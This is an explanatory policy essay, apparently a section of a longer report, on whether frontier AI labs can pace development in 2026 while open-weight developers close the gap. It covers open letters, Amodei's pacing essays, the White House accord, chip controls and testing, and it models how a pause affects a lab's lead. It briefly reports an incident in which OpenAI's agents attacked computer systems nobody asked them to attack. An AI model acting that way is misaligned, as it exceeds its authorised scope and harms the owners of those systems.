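This has not happened so far. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose by only a month between October 2025 and May 2026. Mozilla's analysis of METR's data suggests that open models were improving faster: the length of the tasks they could complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. One reason may be that frontier labs sell the same models that speed up their own research, so rivals' engineers can use them too. That would change if labs kept their best models to themselves for longer or got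 better at blocking rivals' access.

Feedback of this kind could also invalidate the hopeful prediction that cheap open-weight models will make labs more careful. In some economic models of AI races, labs take more care when the prize for winning shrinks, and falling token prices should shrink it. But a lab may value a lead mainly because it helps build the next model, so the prize could grow while prices fall. Oracle could lose websites to MySQL and still make a large profit for decades, but a lab has much less reason to accept second place if it expects the first company that automates AI research to stay ahead for good.

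## Can frontier labs slow down while open-weight developers follow close behind?

A frontier lab with a four-month lead could stop improving its models for two months and still be ahead of open-weight developers, but a six-month stop would put it behind them unless they slowed down too. In 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of slowing down, but open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, are the hardest to include in any agreement.

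### From an open letter to a White House accord

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter dated July 24, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so that weekend, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, while Anthropic did not sign.

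On July 27 Amodei published a statement saying that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called those without dangerous abilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, perhaps in secret and only for its army, and a ban on open-weights models would not prevent that. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

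A third text, "Pacing the Frontier", came out the next day. By August 2, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. On July 29 Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the labs increasingly agreed a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could begin one alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

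Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators should work inside every frontier lab, that labs in democracies should agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments should then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators straight away. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

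On September 29 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these measures limits how fast a lab may develop AI, and no Chinese developer signed.

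The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which gives little reason for confidence in self-regulation.

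In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but repeated that labs had to slow down. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may speed up its own development, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The law was still a proposal at the start of December.

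### Open weights as a check on power

The July 24 letter argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Customers of Claude Fable 5 had experienced one when they lost access to the model for 18 days in June. A company running Kimi on its own servers would have kept access in a similar dispute. Amodei worries that nobody can withdraw published weights, but this also protects companies that run them from suppliers and governments that change their minds.

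Open-weight models could also limit the harm a slowdown does to customers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to improve their models more slowly, each could sell its current model for longer before a rival released a better one, and would have less reason to cut prices. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Such an agreement would harm customers less if they could switch to an open-weight model only a few months behind.

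### How little time restraint buys

The case against publishing very capable weights is that doing so undoes other developers' restraint. If Anthropic is right that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking by September, withholding Mythos Preview in April kept that ability out of general circulation for less than six months.

An open-weight release can also do harm before anyone misuses it, if it leads a more careful developer to decide that caution is not worth the lost sales.

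### Who gains from each position?

Sacks and other critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business from cheaper models. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". His opposition to a ban is some evidence against the accusation, since few policies would help Anthropic's sales more directly. But the measures he prefers, chip controls and action against distillation, would also help sales by weakening the Chinese developers that undercut Claude.

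Mandatory tests would also burden small developers more. If testing cost $30 million a year, that would equal about 10% of Moonshot's annual recurring revenue as of June, but less than 0.1% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, which would spare most start-ups and universities but not Moonshot.

Karpf agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race down, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A limit on everyone's speed would make the leader harder to overtake. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, so his argument applies less to rules that a government writes and enforces. Embedded evaluators, who had begun work at Anthropic by November, partly address his objection by giving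 outsiders a way to check the company's claims.

The companies defending open weights also have a commercial interest, since free models bring Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon more business. OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against open weights after it signed the letter defending them (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). Since nearly everyone in this debate stands to gain from their own position, their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

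### What a pause does to the lead

Suppose a frontier lab's models improve by one point a month, and the best open-weight model is four points behind. The lab stops for P months, while its followers improve by r points a month. When it starts again, its lead is

4 − rP.

The table also shows the result for a seven-month lag, the upper end of the UK AI Security Institute's range for computer security.

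| Length of pause | Followers' speed | Lead afterwards, starting from 4 months | Lead afterwards, starting from 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Unchanged (r = 1) | 2 | 5 |
| 2 months | Halved (r = 0.5) | 3 | 6 |
| 6 months | Unchanged | −2 | 1 |
| 6 months | Halved | 1 | 4 |

*Illustration. Leads are in months of the lab's normal progress, and a negative number means that the followers are ahead.*

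Followers might slow down when a lab stops, because they would have nothing new to copy, but probably not at once. A developer four months behind can still learn from the lab's existing models, and may run out of useful material only when it has nearly caught up. If it kept going at full speed for four months and then dropped to half speed, it would end the six-month pause one point ahead of the lab. A chip shortage could slow it sooner. Moonshot reportedly expects to slow down if it loses its overseas computing power.

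Amodei wants labs to slow down without stopping, and thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If a lab at normal speed would reach the critical level in 12 months and open-weight developers would reach it in 16, halving the lab's speed would push its own date back to 24 months. But open-weight developers who kept going at full speed would still get there in 16, so the slowdown would delay the critical level by four months instead of 12, and anyone could download the first model to reach it.

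If its followers don't slow down, a lab can delay the arrival of the critical level by no more than its lead. A full 12-month delay would require the followers to take at least 24 months to cover their 16 points, which is two thirds of their normal speed or less.

Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. In this example, that holds only if the followers join in or something else slows them down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a similar answer in Amodei's November essay, which says that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A four-month lead would allow a two-month delay, but not a delay of a year or two.

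A single number for the lead also doesn't show how much the lead matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long, and why a small advantage in models should lead to military domination. If temporarily losing the lead would do little damage, labs can pause for longer than the table suggests. But a lab that paused alone would probably lose its place to another frontier lab well before an open-weight developer caught up. An agreement among the frontier labs to pause together would solve that problem, but open-weight developers could still catch up, as the table shows.

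### Which measures would make slowing down easier?

A ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models would do little to slow the developers of those models. Moonshot could keep training models, and customers in other countries could keep using them. Amodei objects that people planning attacks "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The cost would fall on American companies that use or host the models. That cost might look small at first, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol has the same token prices as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but without competition from Kimi, OpenAI would have less reason to keep its prices at that level. Regulators could enforce a ban against cloud hosts and large companies, even for weights that are already public. They would have more trouble with products built on those weights, such as Cursor's Composer 2, whose origin Cursor did not disclose at first,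 and they would have no practical way to reach private copies.

Chip controls affect the followers' speed directly. If they halved that speed, a four-month lead would survive a pause of up to eight months. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was already asking for tighter controls in mid-July, and Amodei now supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress. Chip sellers would lose Chinese customers, and users everywhere would wait longer for better free models. Critics cited by The Decoder argue that the controls mainly encourage China to build its own chip industry, in which case the slowdown would be temporary. The controls cannot remove a published model from circulation, but they can limit how many copies Chinese companies can run.

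Restrictions on chip exports can make an agreement with China harder to reach. Amodei's September essay asked Washington both to deny China advanced chips and to seek its cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the plan would benefit China.

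Action against distillation would slow open-weight developers only to the extent that they rely on it. Much of the burden would fall on frontier labs, which have to detect fraudulent accounts and will sometimes block honest customers by mistake. Badly drafted rules could also restrict ordinary research. The July 24 letter asked policymakers not to confuse distillation, a widely used technique, with misappropriation, and Amodei also wants targeted measures. The Trump administration has considered sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation. Sanctions could deter further distillation, but models already published would keep any capabilities they gained from it.

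Blocking distillation might even cause a lab to lose more of its lead if it pauses later. Followers that rely on a lab's models eventually have to slow down when the lab does. If they lose access to those models and learn to make progress on their own, they will be further behind at first, but they will no longer slow down with the lab.

Mandatory tests could delay every developer equally. A two-month test that applied only to American labs would shrink a four-month lead in the market to two months. If it applied to every developer, it would preserve the lead and delay each dangerous model by two months. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed outside tests for models above a threshold of training compute, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Such a threshold can miss followers that use compute efficiently. By Epoch AI's estimates,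 a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5. Amodei's July proposal refers to "sufficiently capable" models instead, which avoids this gap but requires some testing to determine which models the rule covers.

A fair test would still be harder for open-weight models to pass. Testers would have to assume that users will strip out the safeguards, so a developer might have to remove a dangerous ability that a closed lab could keep while blocking and monitoring its use. Amodei also wants governments to be able to reverse a release. A closed lab can switch its model off, but once weights are published, a government could only order repositories and hosts to take them down. That would stop most law-abiding users, but existing copies would remain.

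Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to testing for biological weapons, which threaten China too. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that the president had turned down broader cooperation. But the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
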